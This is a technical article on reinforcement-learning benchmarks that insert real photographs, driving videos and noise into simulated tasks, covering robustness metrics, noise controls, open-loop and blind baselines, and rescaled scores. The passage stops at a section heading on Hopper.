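# Natural environment benchmarks for reinforcement learning and what they show about robustness to real-world variation

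## How reinforcement learning agents are tested, and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Most of the research takes place in simulators, where mistakes cause no damage and practice is inexpensive. Simulated worlds are far more uniform than the real one. The background, the lighting and the weight of a robot's leg usually stay the same from trial to trial. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) proposed benchmarks that put data recorded from the real world, such as photographs, video or weather records, into simulated tasks. These benchmarks test whether an agent copes with variation that nobody programmed.

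### The task as a decision process

Balancing a pole on a cart is a standard small example. A free hinge joins the pole to the cart, and the agent keeps the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) includes a version in which the pole starts near upright and each action is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the direction and strength of the push. At every time step the agent collects a reward between 0 and 1, close to 1 when the pole is where it should be. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. One run of the task is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in an episode is its return.

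The state of this simulated world consists of four numbers, which give the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. The agent receives an observation, which can differ considerably from the state. By default, the Control Suite supplies five numbers from which the full state can be recovered, but a few lines of code replace them with images from a simulated camera. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so an agent that sees only one cannot tell whether the pole is falling or swinging back up. The usual remedy is to give the agent several successive frames at once. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe this "frame stacking" as a way to make the direction of motion visible.

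The formal name for such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" that the agent may see less than the whole state. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple of seven parts:

$$M = (S, A, O, R, T, \phi, p)$$

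| Part | Meaning | In the pole task |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states | Every combination of the four numbers |
| $A$ | The possible actions | Pushes from −1 to 1 |
| $O$ | The possible observations | Every picture the camera could deliver |
| $R$ | The reward function | Close to 1 for an upright pole, lower otherwise |
| $T$ | The dynamics: how likely each next state is, given the present state and action | The physics of cart, hinge and pole |
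| $\phi$ | The observation function, which turns a state into an observation | The camera and the drawing of the scene |
| $p$ | The distribution of starting states | A pole near the upright, slightly different each time |

If the agent sees the state directly, $O$ and $\phi$ drop out and what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process. In either case the agent's task is to find a policy $\pi$ with a high expected return. For an episode of $H$ steps with reward $r_t$ at step $t$, this is

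$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything random in the task, including the starting state. Many learning algorithms internally give later rewards less weight, a practice known as discounting, but the scores that researchers report are usually plain sums.

Testers can describe a perturbation, meaning any change they make to the task, by naming the part of the tuple it alters. Repainting the floor changes $\phi$. The pole moves exactly as before and the correct pushes are the same, so an agent that now drops the pole does so because the picture changed. A heavier pole changes $T$. The first picture may look just as it did in training, but the correct pushes are different. Starting the pole at a steeper tilt changes $p$, and rewarding the agent for keeping the cart at the left end of its track changes $R$.

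*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) inserts "disruptors" at three points in the loop between agent and environment: between the environment and the agent's observation, between the agent's chosen action and its execution, and in the environment itself. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses six finer categories: observation, action, dynamics, reward, latency (delays in sensing or acting) and semantics (changes to the scene, such as new colours or a relocated goal). These categories can overlap, since moving a goal can change the image the agent sees, the dynamics and the reward together.

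Benchmarks vary some parts of an environment more often than others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and many varied more than one of these. Ten varied only the observation, while one varied only the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues say this is because it is easier to change how a simulator draws a scene than to build a physics engine with adjustable settings.

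### The plain simulators

Researchers often test agents on three families of simulated tasks. The oldest is the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977. The agent sees a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses among 18 joystick actions; the reward is typically the change in the game's score. Because the console has only 128 bytes of working memory, researchers can also give the agent all of it, which is very close to the game's true state. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised to find that an agent reading the memory did no better than agents reading the screen. The memory contains the relevant information, but not necessarily in a form that is easy to learn from.

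MuJoCo is a physics engine, a program that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. Researchers use it for tasks such as making a one-legged hopper or a simplified cheetah run. The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of tasks built on MuJoCo with a common scoring scheme. Each step yields a reward of at most 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores range from 0 to 1,000 on almost every task. A score of 900 on the pole-balancing task means that the agent collected nine tenths of the available reward, but not necessarily that it kept the pole up for nine tenths of the time.

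As of 2026, the easier of these tasks are beginner exercises. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) reimplements most of the Control Suite to introduce newcomers to its robot-learning software. *WarpSAC* (2026), which presents a learning algorithm, reports results from the suite only for the humanoid and dog, whose bodies take 21 and 38 control signals at once. A high score on the plain pole task is now weak evidence of an agent's ability, but how much the score drops under a perturbation can still be informative.

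For a long time, researchers trained and tested each agent in the same simulator. This was partly practical. Learning takes an enormous number of interactions, and Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on how the field uses simulators, that simulation lets researchers try ideas quickly and cheaply and run controlled experiments, whereas a trial in a working data centre, for example, is much harder to run. A shared simulator also lets laboratories compare results. But the practice also followed from how the problem was defined. Kirk and colleagues explain that the classical problem was to learn within a single decision process, so there was no second environment to test in, and "generalisation" meant coping with states of that process that the agent had not yet visited.

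Bellemare and colleagues, who built the early Atari benchmark, warned that evaluating an algorithm on its own training data can grossly overestimate its performance, so they set aside five games for tuning and 50 for testing. This split tested whether an algorithm's design worked on new games, but not whether a trained agent did, because the agent practised each test game for 5,000 episodes before playing 500 more, without learning, for its score. Machado and colleagues later pointed out that the original Atari environment was fully deterministic, so an agent could earn a high score by memorising one good sequence of actions. Tassa and colleagues made this kind of memorisation harder by varying the starting state of each task, but the physics and scenery remained the same as in training.

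Training and testing in the same simulated environments is still typical of widely used robot benchmarks, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation. *RoboLab* attributes two problems to this practice: agents overfit to a simulator's quirks, and benchmarks quickly stop distinguishing between methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists overfitting to one scenario among the field's standard failures. It recommends using different distributions of conditions for training, tuning and the final test, and holding out whole scenarios as well as random seeds (the numbers that fix a simulator's random choices).

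Vandergrift and colleagues also distinguish between two uses of a simulator, which affect how to interpret a score. Some researchers want to solve the simulator itself. For example, an engineer with a model of a planned wastewater plant wants the best controller for that model, so overfitting to it is hardly a fault. Others use the simulator as a proxy for conditions they cannot yet test in. Natural environment benchmarks are proxies. An agent that plays Atari in front of traffic footage has no practical use, so its score is useful only as evidence about other settings.

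### Robustness, generalisation and adaptation

Suppose an agent has learned to balance the pole against a plain background and gets a return of 950. A tester then freezes the policy so that it can't learn any more, puts street video behind the pole, and measures a return of 600.

The 600 measures zero-shot generalisation: performance in unseen conditions without any further training. Robustness is how well the fixed policy keeps its return when conditions depart from those of training, so it is a matter of 600 compared with 950. Kirk and colleagues call the difference the generalisation gap,

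$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

which here is 350. They advise against relying on it alone. A policy that pushes the cart at random might score 300 with or without the video, for a gap of zero, and in the narrow sense it is perfectly robust. It is also useless. The gap needs the test score beside it.

If the agent is instead allowed to practise for 50 episodes in front of the video and then scores 900, the tester has measured adaptation. Adaptation and zero-shot performance can overlap, because a policy with memory can adjust without further training. For example, it may detect within a few steps that the pole is heavier than usual and push harder for the rest of the episode. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot as long as it happens within a single episode.

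The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. Kirk and colleagues argue for zero-shot tests partly on grounds of safety, because an agent has to behave acceptably from its first moment in a new setting, and an organisation that audits a policy would have to repeat the audit each time the policy changed. Vandergrift and colleagues consider agents that keep learning after deployment, such as one that controls chemical dosing in a water treatment plant. For such an agent, a zero-shot test can mislead because it freezes the policy and so leaves out the effects of mistakes made while learning. Most robustness benchmarks use zero-shot tests. Chen and colleagues, for example, freeze every policy after training and run it through the same grid of perturbations, with 20 episodes per condition and five separately trained copies of each agent.

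### Average return and worst-case return

A test with many conditions yields many returns, and someone has to boil them down. Kirk and colleagues represent a condition as a context $c$, an extra part of the state that stays fixed throughout an episode; it might determine which video plays or how much the pole weighs. Let $J(\pi, c)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in condition $c$, let $C$ be the set of test conditions, and let $p(c)$ now stand for the weight given to each, with the weights adding up to 1. The average return is

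$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \sum_{c \in C} p(c)\, J(\pi, c)$$

and the worst-case return is

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{c \in C} J(\pi, c)$$

The two can disagree about which policy is better. Take two policies for the pole task and four equally weighted conditions, with invented scores:

| Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 980 | 720 |
| Street video | 940 | 700 |
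| Dim light | 900 | 690 |
| Tilted camera | 220 | 650 |
| **Average** | **760** | **690** |
| **Worst case** | **220** | **650** |

Policy A's average score is 70 points higher than policy B's, but its worst-case score is 430 points lower. Both rankings are valid. A is the sensible choice if cameras seldom tilt and a dropped pole takes only a minute to fix, but B is better if a single bad condition can wreck the machine. If the other three conditions are equally common, A keeps its higher average until tilted cameras make up about 36 per cent of cases.

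The average over conditions depends on their weights, and equal weights are often chosen only for convenience. The worst case needs no weights, but it depends on which conditions are tested. Adding a condition can lower it but never raise it, so a policy tested under few conditions tends to look safer than it is. The worst case is also the lowest score for a condition, not for an episode, because $J(\pi, c)$ is an average over episodes. A policy that scores 1000 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth still averages 900.

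In the research literature "robust reinforcement learning" often refers specifically to the worst case. Its classical problem, as Chen and colleagues state it, is to find the policy with the highest return under the least favourable dynamics in a given set, usually called an uncertainty set:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P, r_0)$$

Here $P$ is one candidate for the dynamics (the $T$ of the tuple), $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of candidates, $r_0$ is the original reward, and $\inf$ is in effect a minimum. However, when the same researchers compare 20 algorithms across 220 perturbations, their headline scores are averages. On a scale where two fixed reference returns mark 0 and 100, methods designed for robustness average 10.3 points more than ordinary ones under the mildest perturbations and 5.1 points more under the most severe. These averages measure typical performance, so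 a method could score well while failing badly in a few conditions.

Both measures require a list of test conditions. A tester can write the list by hand, making the pole heavier or the hinge stiffer one number at a time, or can fill it with recordings of real streets, rooms and weather. What do the recordings add to a test that programmed variation lacks? How does coping with them differ from coping with a changed mass or friction? How well does a high score predict an agent's performance outside the simulator?

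## Natural signal in simulated tasks: the 2018 proposal

The argument for putting recordings into simulators starts from how little code the simulators contain. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the original source code of some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes, and the core code of the MuJoCo physics engine about one megabyte. A standard stereo camera for robots produces more than 10 megabytes per second, so it matches the size of the engine's core code in a tenth of a second. Measured by description length, the simulators are trivially simple. An agent's success in them is therefore weak evidence that it can cope with a world that takes far more data to describe.

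Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep using simulators but feed natural signal into them. They set four requirements for the benchmarks: some of the complexity of the natural world, fast and plentiful data, a fair separation between training and test, and easy replication and comparison. Working robots provide the complexity, but few laboratories can repeat an experiment on someone else's machine. Plain simulators are fast and easy to share but lack this complexity. Public collections of photographs and videos offered a way to combine these strengths. They are easy to download, and many are already divided into training and test sets.

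### Does a short description make a task easy?

Description length has an exact counterpart in mathematics, Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of data $x$ and a universal computer $U$, it is the length of the shortest program $p$ that outputs $x$ and stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because it has no pattern that a short program could use to print it.

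The 2018 comparison does not quite match this definition, because it compares the size of a program with the raw output of a sensor. An Atari emulator also has a large output, about two million pixels per second at 60 frames per second. A fairer comparison would be between the game's code and the shortest program that could generate the camera's footage. Nobody knows how long that program is, but it is probably far longer than 100 kilobytes, because real footage is full of detail that no simple rule predicts. So the claim that the simulators are small very likely holds, but it does not establish that they are easy.

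Some very hard tasks have very short rules. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules and a learning algorithm alone, both of which are simple to describe. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, go further with Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which the next colour of each cell depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. That makes eight cases, so the whole rule fits into a single byte, yet the system can carry out any computation. Kumar and colleagues showed neural networks part of such a row and had them predict what came next. The prediction error fell roughly as a power of the network's depth,

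$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{c^{k}}\right)$$

where $c$ is the capacity of the learner and $k$ a positive constant. If $k$ is 1, a tenfold cut in error takes ten times the capacity, however large the network already is. A learner of limited size never finishes learning this one-byte world.

The history of Atari also counts against file size as a measure of difficulty, because the games are small programs but took years to master. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), an agent that learned directly from screen pixels reached human-level play on six games in 2013, and success on 57 games came only in 2020.

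The reverse also happens: a task can have an enormous description and be easy. Suppose the agent in the pole task reads the pole's angle from a sensor, and someone projects a feature film on the wall behind it. The description of this world has grown by gigabytes, but the correct pushes are the same. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, therefore looks for difficulty in the policies that succeed. An environment is easy if many simple policies achieve good results in it, and otherwise it is difficult. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) considers a formula along these lines,

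$$\hbar(\mu) = \min_{\pi} \frac{L(\pi)}{\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]}$$

where $L(\pi)$ is the length of policy $\pi$ in bits and $R(\pi,\mu)$ is what it earns in environment $\mu$. To take invented numbers, if the best ratio for the pole comes from a 500-bit policy that earns 1,000, the difficulty is half a bit per unit of reward. If the agent has to work from camera images and the best policy takes 50,000 bits for the same reward, the difficulty is a hundred times greater. Hernández-Orallo's *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adds the cost of finding the policy, and defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to acquire an acceptable one, including the steps spent checking it.

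By these definitions, a video makes a task harder only if it complicates the policy or the search for it. That can easily happen when the agent sees only pixels. A policy can treat any bright spot on a black screen as part of the game, but it has to distinguish a ball from a headlight when the background shows traffic.

The argument from size is stronger as a claim about evidence. A large enough agent can learn nearly everything about a small simulator, but it may never be able to do so in the real world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two opposing views of this. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, and that the world grows more complex as computers grow more powerful. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*,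 Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive a version of it from the fact that an agent is part of its world, which must therefore have more capacity than the agent does. The opposing view builds on the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues. As models grow and have to solve more tasks, fewer functions can solve them all, so large models should converge on the process that generates reality, and agents trained inside them should transfer to the real world automatically. On either view, a 100-kilobyte game leaves out a great deal. If the first view is right, every simulator will leave something out, and recordings are an easy way to put some of it back. If the second is right, recordings are a stopgap until learned simulators are good enough.

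### Two tasks inside photographs

The first two families of tasks in the 2018 proposal turn a photograph into a place the agent can move around in. These tasks are as simple as a board game, and the complexity comes from the photograph.

In the classification task, the image starts out hidden by a mask and the agent begins at a random position. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, which uncovers a small square window of the image, and assigns a probability to each class. It receives the full-size image with the unexplored parts still hidden. The episode ends when the agent classifies the image correctly or after 20 steps, and each step with a wrong classification brings a penalty of 0.1. The images come from three standard collections, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Zhang and colleagues kept each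 collection's official split into training and test sets, so the agents were tested on images they had not seen in training.

Suppose the hidden image is a 7. The agent uncovers a blank corner and guesses 1, moves right and guesses 1 again, finds part of a horizontal stroke and guesses 5, then 2, and on the fifth step, with the top of the diagonal in view, guesses 7. If a correct guess pays $r_c$, the return is

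$$4 \times (-0.1) + r_c = r_c - 0.4$$

An agent that is still wrong after 20 steps ends with −2. Zhang and colleagues do not state the value of $r_c$, and their released code covers only the Atari tasks. However, they report average rewards close to 1 on MNIST, which would be impossible if a correct guess earned no reward, because the highest possible return would then be 0. A reward of 1 would fit these results and make the return in this example 0.6.

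If $r_c$ is indeed 1, an agent can earn a middling score on a ten-class task without recognizing the image. An agent that ignores what the picture shows and names the ten digits in turn, using the growing uncovered area as a counter, makes 4.5 wrong guesses on average and earns 0.55. If it picks a digit at random each time, it earns about 0.09. With 100 classes, an agent that works through the list runs out of steps four times out of five and averages about −1.6. A score near 1 on MNIST does require using the picture's content, but part of any drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 comes from the longer list of classes.

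The experiments compared three learning algorithms, A2C, ACKTR and PPO. All three adjust the policy directly, using a separate estimate of expected reward, and ACKTR and PPO also limit how much each update can change the policy. With a small network of three convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns), PPO and ACKTR came close to the top reward on MNIST. All three algorithms did worse on the CIFAR photographs, and A2C was the weakest throughout.

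Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the CIFAR-10 task for PPO, using windows 2, 5 and 7 pixels wide and episode limits of 10, 20 and 40 steps. Larger windows helped early in training, but the 2-pixel window eventually scored highest. Scores were higher when episodes were shorter. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more immediate rewards, which make learning easier. Accumulated penalties may also contribute, since an agent stuck on a wrong answer loses 1 point under a 10-step limit and 4 points under a 40-step limit.

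The second task uses Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with the objects outlined. The agent has a footprint 10 pixels wide and starts at the centre of a 256 by 256 pixel image. It receives the name of a class of object, such as a car, and has 200 steps to find one. If its footprint overlaps an object of that class, it earns 1 and the episode ends; all other steps earn 0. The return is therefore the same whether the agent reaches the car in 3 steps or 199, and the average return is the share of episodes in which the agent finds its object.

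A2C and ACKTR found the object in at most about 40 per cent of episodes. PPO, which had beaten both at classification, failed to learn this task at all. The 40 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random walk would succeed, since it would find roads and buildings, which fill much of a street photograph, more often than traffic signs. The ranking of the algorithms differed between the two image tasks, even though the agent moved in the same four directions in both.

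Zhang and colleagues put most stress on the effect of network size. They replaced the three-layer network with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that had been very successful at image recognition. PPO kept its scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but ACKTR and A2C scored much lower, and no algorithm worked well with the larger network on CIFAR-100. Scores on Cityscapes dropped slightly further. In ordinary image recognition the network receives the correct label for every training picture, whereas here it receives only a penalty of 0.1 for a guess, which may be too little information to train so many layers. These results describe the algorithms of 2018, but the methodological point still applies. An ordinary game score mixes the difficulty of seeing with the difficulty of acting, and a task with trivial rules and real pictures partly separates them. The separation is incomplete because, by Kirk and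 colleagues' classification, these tasks vary the starting state, the observation and the reward all at once.

### Driving videos behind Atari games

The third family keeps an existing game and changes only its background. Many Atari games take place on a black screen. At every step, a program finds the black pixels and fills them with the corresponding pixels of a video frame:

$$\tilde{o}_t = m_t \odot b_t + (1 - m_t) \odot o_t$$

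Here $o_t$ is the original screen, $b_t$ is the video frame, $m_t$ is a mask that is 1 where the screen is black and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. This changes only the observation function $\phi$, not the dynamics or the reward. Zhang and colleagues left open how to put natural signal into the dynamics.

The videos were 840 clips of driving cars from Kinetics, a large public collection. Zhang and colleagues played each clip's frames in order so that the background would move like real traffic. The agent received each screen along with the previous three, all in greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels.

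The masking rule in the code that Facebook released is crude. It checks red, green and blue separately for an exact match with the background colour, so a game object with no blue takes its blue value from the video. The rule also requires the background to be a single known colour, so Zhang and colleagues chose mainly games with black backgrounds. A later project that reused Facebook's code had to enter a different colour for Pong, whose background is not black.

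They selected 16 games and ran four algorithms on each, with and without video. Three were the algorithms from the image tasks, and the fourth was DQN, which estimates the future reward of each joystick action and picks the highest. They trained each agent from five random seeds. The effect of the video ranged from complete failure in some games to a small drop in performance in others.

Driving videos make the screen unpredictable as well as natural, and unpredictability alone might explain why agents did worse. As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the black pixels in four of the games with Gaussian noise, random values drawn anew for every frame. In all four games, agents generally did best on the plain background, worse with noise and worst with video.

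The sizes of the gaps differed between games. In Amidar, where the player moves along the lines of a grid and avoids pursuers, ACKTR and PPO did almost as well with noise as on the plain background, but their scores collapsed with video. In Beamrider, a space shooting game, every algorithm failed to find a good policy with either noise or video. Amidar is more informative because the agents coped with random speckle, so something else about the video must have caused the collapse. Beamrider does not help to distinguish noise from video, because the scores of agents that already fail with noise cannot fall much further.

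These scores measure how well an agent can learn a game with clutter in the background, rather than robustness in the strict sense. The agents trained with the altered backgrounds from the start, and the test clips came from the same 840 as the training clips. A zero-shot test, in which agents train on a black background and see traffic only afterwards, would probably be harder.

Small differences between the scores also deserve caution, because Zhang and colleagues could reproduce the published plain-Atari results for only some games with the default settings, and two public implementations of the same algorithms gave very different scores. They also added the driving videos to four MuJoCo walking and swimming tasks, but left these tasks out of the proposed benchmarks after finding that agents did equally well when the image was pure noise.

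The benchmark only partly met the requirement of easy replication. Zhang and colleagues' public repository contains code for the Atari tasks but not the image tasks, and users have to supply their own images or videos, so two laboratories with different clips would be running different tests under the same name. The repository was last updated in May 2019, on the day it was created, and is now archived.

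### What the noise control isolates

Zhang and colleagues used the noise control to test whether agents struggled with video merely because the screen was no longer deterministic. If that were the reason, noise should have hurt performance as much as video did, and in Amidar it clearly did not. But the control does not show that agents struggled because the video was natural, since noise and video differ in several other ways.

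One of them is brightness. In the code that Facebook released, the noise has a spread of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the program sets negative values to zero. About half of the values are therefore zero and the average is about 20, so the noisy background is much darker than ordinary daytime traffic. Shrinking the screen to 84 by 84 pixels widens the difference between the two backgrounds, because blending neighbouring pixels smooths out much of the speckle but leaves the outline of a car intact.

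The remaining differences are easier to see next to two other backgrounds that researchers have used since:

| Background | Changes over time | Has shapes and edges | Moves smoothly | Comes from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain black | No | No | No | No |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | No | No | No |
| Programmed moving balls | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Video frames in random order | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
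| Video in its original order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Video differs from noise in three properties. The moving balls have all but one of the video's properties, and video frames in random order lack only the smooth motion.

*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) compared three agents on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, each with a plain background, with coloured balls bouncing behind the robot, and with Kinetics video. Each agent learned a world model, which predicts future states and rewards, but they trained it in different ways. All three performed about equally well on the plain background. One agent, which learned by predicting its own internal summary of future images, failed on all three tasks when the balls were added, so structured motion can severely harm performance even without natural data. Another agent, Dreamer, which learns by reconstructing every image it sees,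 coped with the balls, though it did clearly worse on one task, but it made no significant progress with video. The video may have been harder for Dreamer because it was natural, or only because it filled the screen with more detail than a few balls do.

*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) separated motion from content by playing the frames of background videos either in sequence or in random order. It tested five kinds of agent, plus a variant of its own agent, on six Control Suite tasks. Only its own agent and the variant were robust to both conditions. Since both used the same kind of pictures, coping with cluttered images and coping with smoothly moving clutter appear to be partly separate abilities. The 2018 experiment could not have shown this, because its video had both cluttered images and smooth motion, while its noise had neither.

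The ordering of plain, noise and video backgrounds also bears on the argument from size. No program much shorter than truly random noise can reproduce it, so by description length a noisy background should be more complex than a video, whose successive frames are nearly alike. In practice the noise came from a pseudorandom generator, which needs only a few lines of code and a starting number, so it adds almost nothing to the game's description length. Noise therefore ranks either above video or barely above a black screen, depending on whether it is truly random. An Atari agent could not tell the two kinds of noise apart, so the difference between them cannot explain how hard the game is for the agent.

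Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can absorb from data. They separate this structure from information that such a learner can never predict. Pictures of animals contain a lot of structure, but the same pictures with their pixels shuffled contain very little. Finzi and colleagues did not study agents playing games, but the distinction suggests an explanation for Amidar. A network gains nothing by modelling noise and may average it out, whereas traffic is full of regular patterns that it can learn but that don't help it play.

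## Tasks that can be solved without looking

Zhang and colleagues' pure-noise result in MuJoCo points to a problem for any visual benchmark. An agent may do well with natural video in the background because it ignores its visual input.

### Open-loop control

Engineers call a controller closed-loop if its actions depend on sensor readings, and open-loop if they don't. A thermostat is closed-loop because it switches the heating according to the temperature. A toaster that heats for two minutes, whatever the state of the bread, is open-loop. In the notation of reinforcement learning, a simple closed-loop policy chooses its action from the current observation, while an open-loop policy needs only the time:

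$$a_t = \pi(o_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_t = f(t)$$

For a walking robot, $f$ can be a rhythm that swings the legs back and forth. The same motion will work in every episode if the floor is flat, the robot starts in nearly the same posture every time, and nothing pushes it.

A video background changes the observation $o_t$, but an open-loop policy $f(t)$ does not use $o_t$, so its expected return is the same in front of traffic, in the dark or with a broken camera. Its generalisation gap is therefore zero, like that of a random policy, but its return can be high enough for it to be mistaken for a robust policy. A heavier leg or a sudden shove can still sharply reduce its return, because the same actions then produce different movement.

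### The pure-noise test

The four MuJoCo robots were Hopper (a single leg), Swimmer (a jointed chain), Ant (a body on four legs) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). In these tasks, agents usually receive the positions and speeds of the joints. Zhang and colleagues instead gave them images from a camera that follows the robot, and replaced the floor with frames of driving video. The video made little difference to performance, with small drops mainly in HalfCheetah and Hopper. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned policies that ignored the image.

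To check whether the agents were using the images, Zhang and colleagues replaced the entire observation with Gaussian noise and trained the agents again. This was harsher than the noise control in Atari, which left the game's objects visible. In MuJoCo the robot was no longer visible at all, yet PPO and A2C learned policies about as good as the ones trained on real images. The researchers concluded that the algorithms were treating these tasks as open-loop problems, and they recommended pure noise as a general test for open-loop policies.

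The test shows that the agents did not need images to reach those scores, but agents trained on images may still have used them, since two policies can earn the same return in different ways. A more direct check would be to freeze a policy trained on images, feed it noise and see whether its return drops.

The score of agents that received only noise may also have been easy to match. The networks that Zhang and colleagues describe have no memory, and random noise carries no information about timing, so an agent that receives only noise has to draw every action from much the same distribution and cannot time its movements well enough to repeat a stride. If agents with real images did no better, part of the explanation is probably that PPO and A2C learned little from the images.

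Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, measured how far a blind policy can get when it does have a clock. Each joint $i$ follows a wave,

$$q_i(t) = A_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \delta_i) + b_i$$

where $q_i$ is the desired joint position, $A_i$ the size of the swing, $\delta_i$ its timing relative to the other joints and $b_i$ its midpoint. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while it supports the body. An optimiser tuned about a dozen such numbers for each robot. On five MuJoCo tasks (the four above and a two-legged walker), these oscillators performed about as well as PPO, which had 800 times as many parameters and could read the joints. They did worse than SAC, a stronger learning algorithm, on every task except Swimmer. So a blind rhythm earns a respectable score on these tasks,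 but a good learner can usually earn more by using feedback.

The oscillator policy used no observations, but the oscillators still had some feedback, because a low-level controller turned the desired positions into motor forces, and such controllers normally use the measured joint position. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor or made it fail, the oscillators' scores stayed the same and SAC's fell quickly. When they pushed the robots at random about 50 times per episode, the oscillators' scores fell too. Pushes can therefore help distinguish a policy that copes with bad images from one that never uses them.

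Controllers that ignore observations can sometimes transfer better from simulation to a real robot. Raffin and colleagues also trained controllers in simulation for a four-legged robot the size of a cat. SAC reached 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot, where its jerky commands worked badly. The oscillators, which ignore observations, slowed from 0.55 to 0.36.

### Blind baselines in visual benchmarks

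A blind baseline is the score of an agent that cannot see anything relevant to the task. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) included one in *The Distracting Control Suite*, a benchmark that adds video backgrounds, colour changes and camera shifts to six DeepMind Control Suite tasks. For this baseline, they kept the distractions at medium strength and turned the camera backwards so that it filmed the scenery instead of the robot.

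When the distractions moved during the episode, the tested methods "only barely" beat the blind baseline. The best of them, QT-Opt with randomly cropped training images, averaged 103 points out of 1,000, compared with 820 without distractions. The agents had trained with the distractions, so the low scores reflect a failure to learn with them present, not only a failure to handle something new. Without the blind baseline, a reader might take the 103 points as evidence that the agents were making some use of the images.

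A policy can also come to ignore its images by accident. In *RL-ViGen*, a benchmark for visual generalisation, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained agents to drive in a simulator and then changed the weather and lighting. One method, DrQ, kept some of its performance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its policy had collapsed and produced the same distribution of actions whatever the image. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible for an agent trained on highways, where holding a steady course already earns reward. Feeding the frozen policy noise or images from a different road would test it.

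### Rescaling a score

Testers often report the share of the plain-background score that an agent keeps under a perturbation. This treats zero as the score of an agent that sees nothing, which is wrong whenever a blind agent can earn something. A better scale runs from the blind score to the clean one:

$$S = \frac{J_{\text{video}} - J_{\text{blind}}}{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{blind}}}$$

An agent that does no better than a blind one gets 0, and an agent that loses nothing to the video gets 1. Take the pole-balancing agent whose return fell from 950 to 600 in front of street video, and suppose that a blind agent earns 300. Compare it with a running robot, also with invented scores:

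| | Pole balancing | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 950 | 800 |
| Street video | 600 | 640 |
| Blind agent | 300 | 600 |
| **Share of plain score kept** | **63%** | **80%** |
| **Rescaled score** | **46%** | **20%** |

The runner is more robust by the ordinary measure, but the pole agent scores much higher after rescaling because the runner could earn most of its score without looking. The runner kept only 40 of the 200 points that vision added.

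The same arithmetic changes the result from the Distracting Control Suite. As a share of the clean score, 103 out of 820 is 13 per cent. Stone and colleagues show the blind score only as a bar in a chart, but if it were 95, the rescaled score would be

$$\frac{103 - 95}{820 - 95} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1 per cent.

Rescaled scores are less reliable when the blind and clean scores are close together, because small errors then have large effects. A 20-point change in the score with video would move the runner's rescaled score by 10 percentage points but the pole agent's by only 3. If the blind and clean scores are equal, the formula divides by zero and the task cannot measure visual robustness. The two scores were roughly equal for PPO and A2C on the four MuJoCo tasks. The rescaled score can also be negative, which means that the agent would have done better without visual input.

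### Two versions of Hopper

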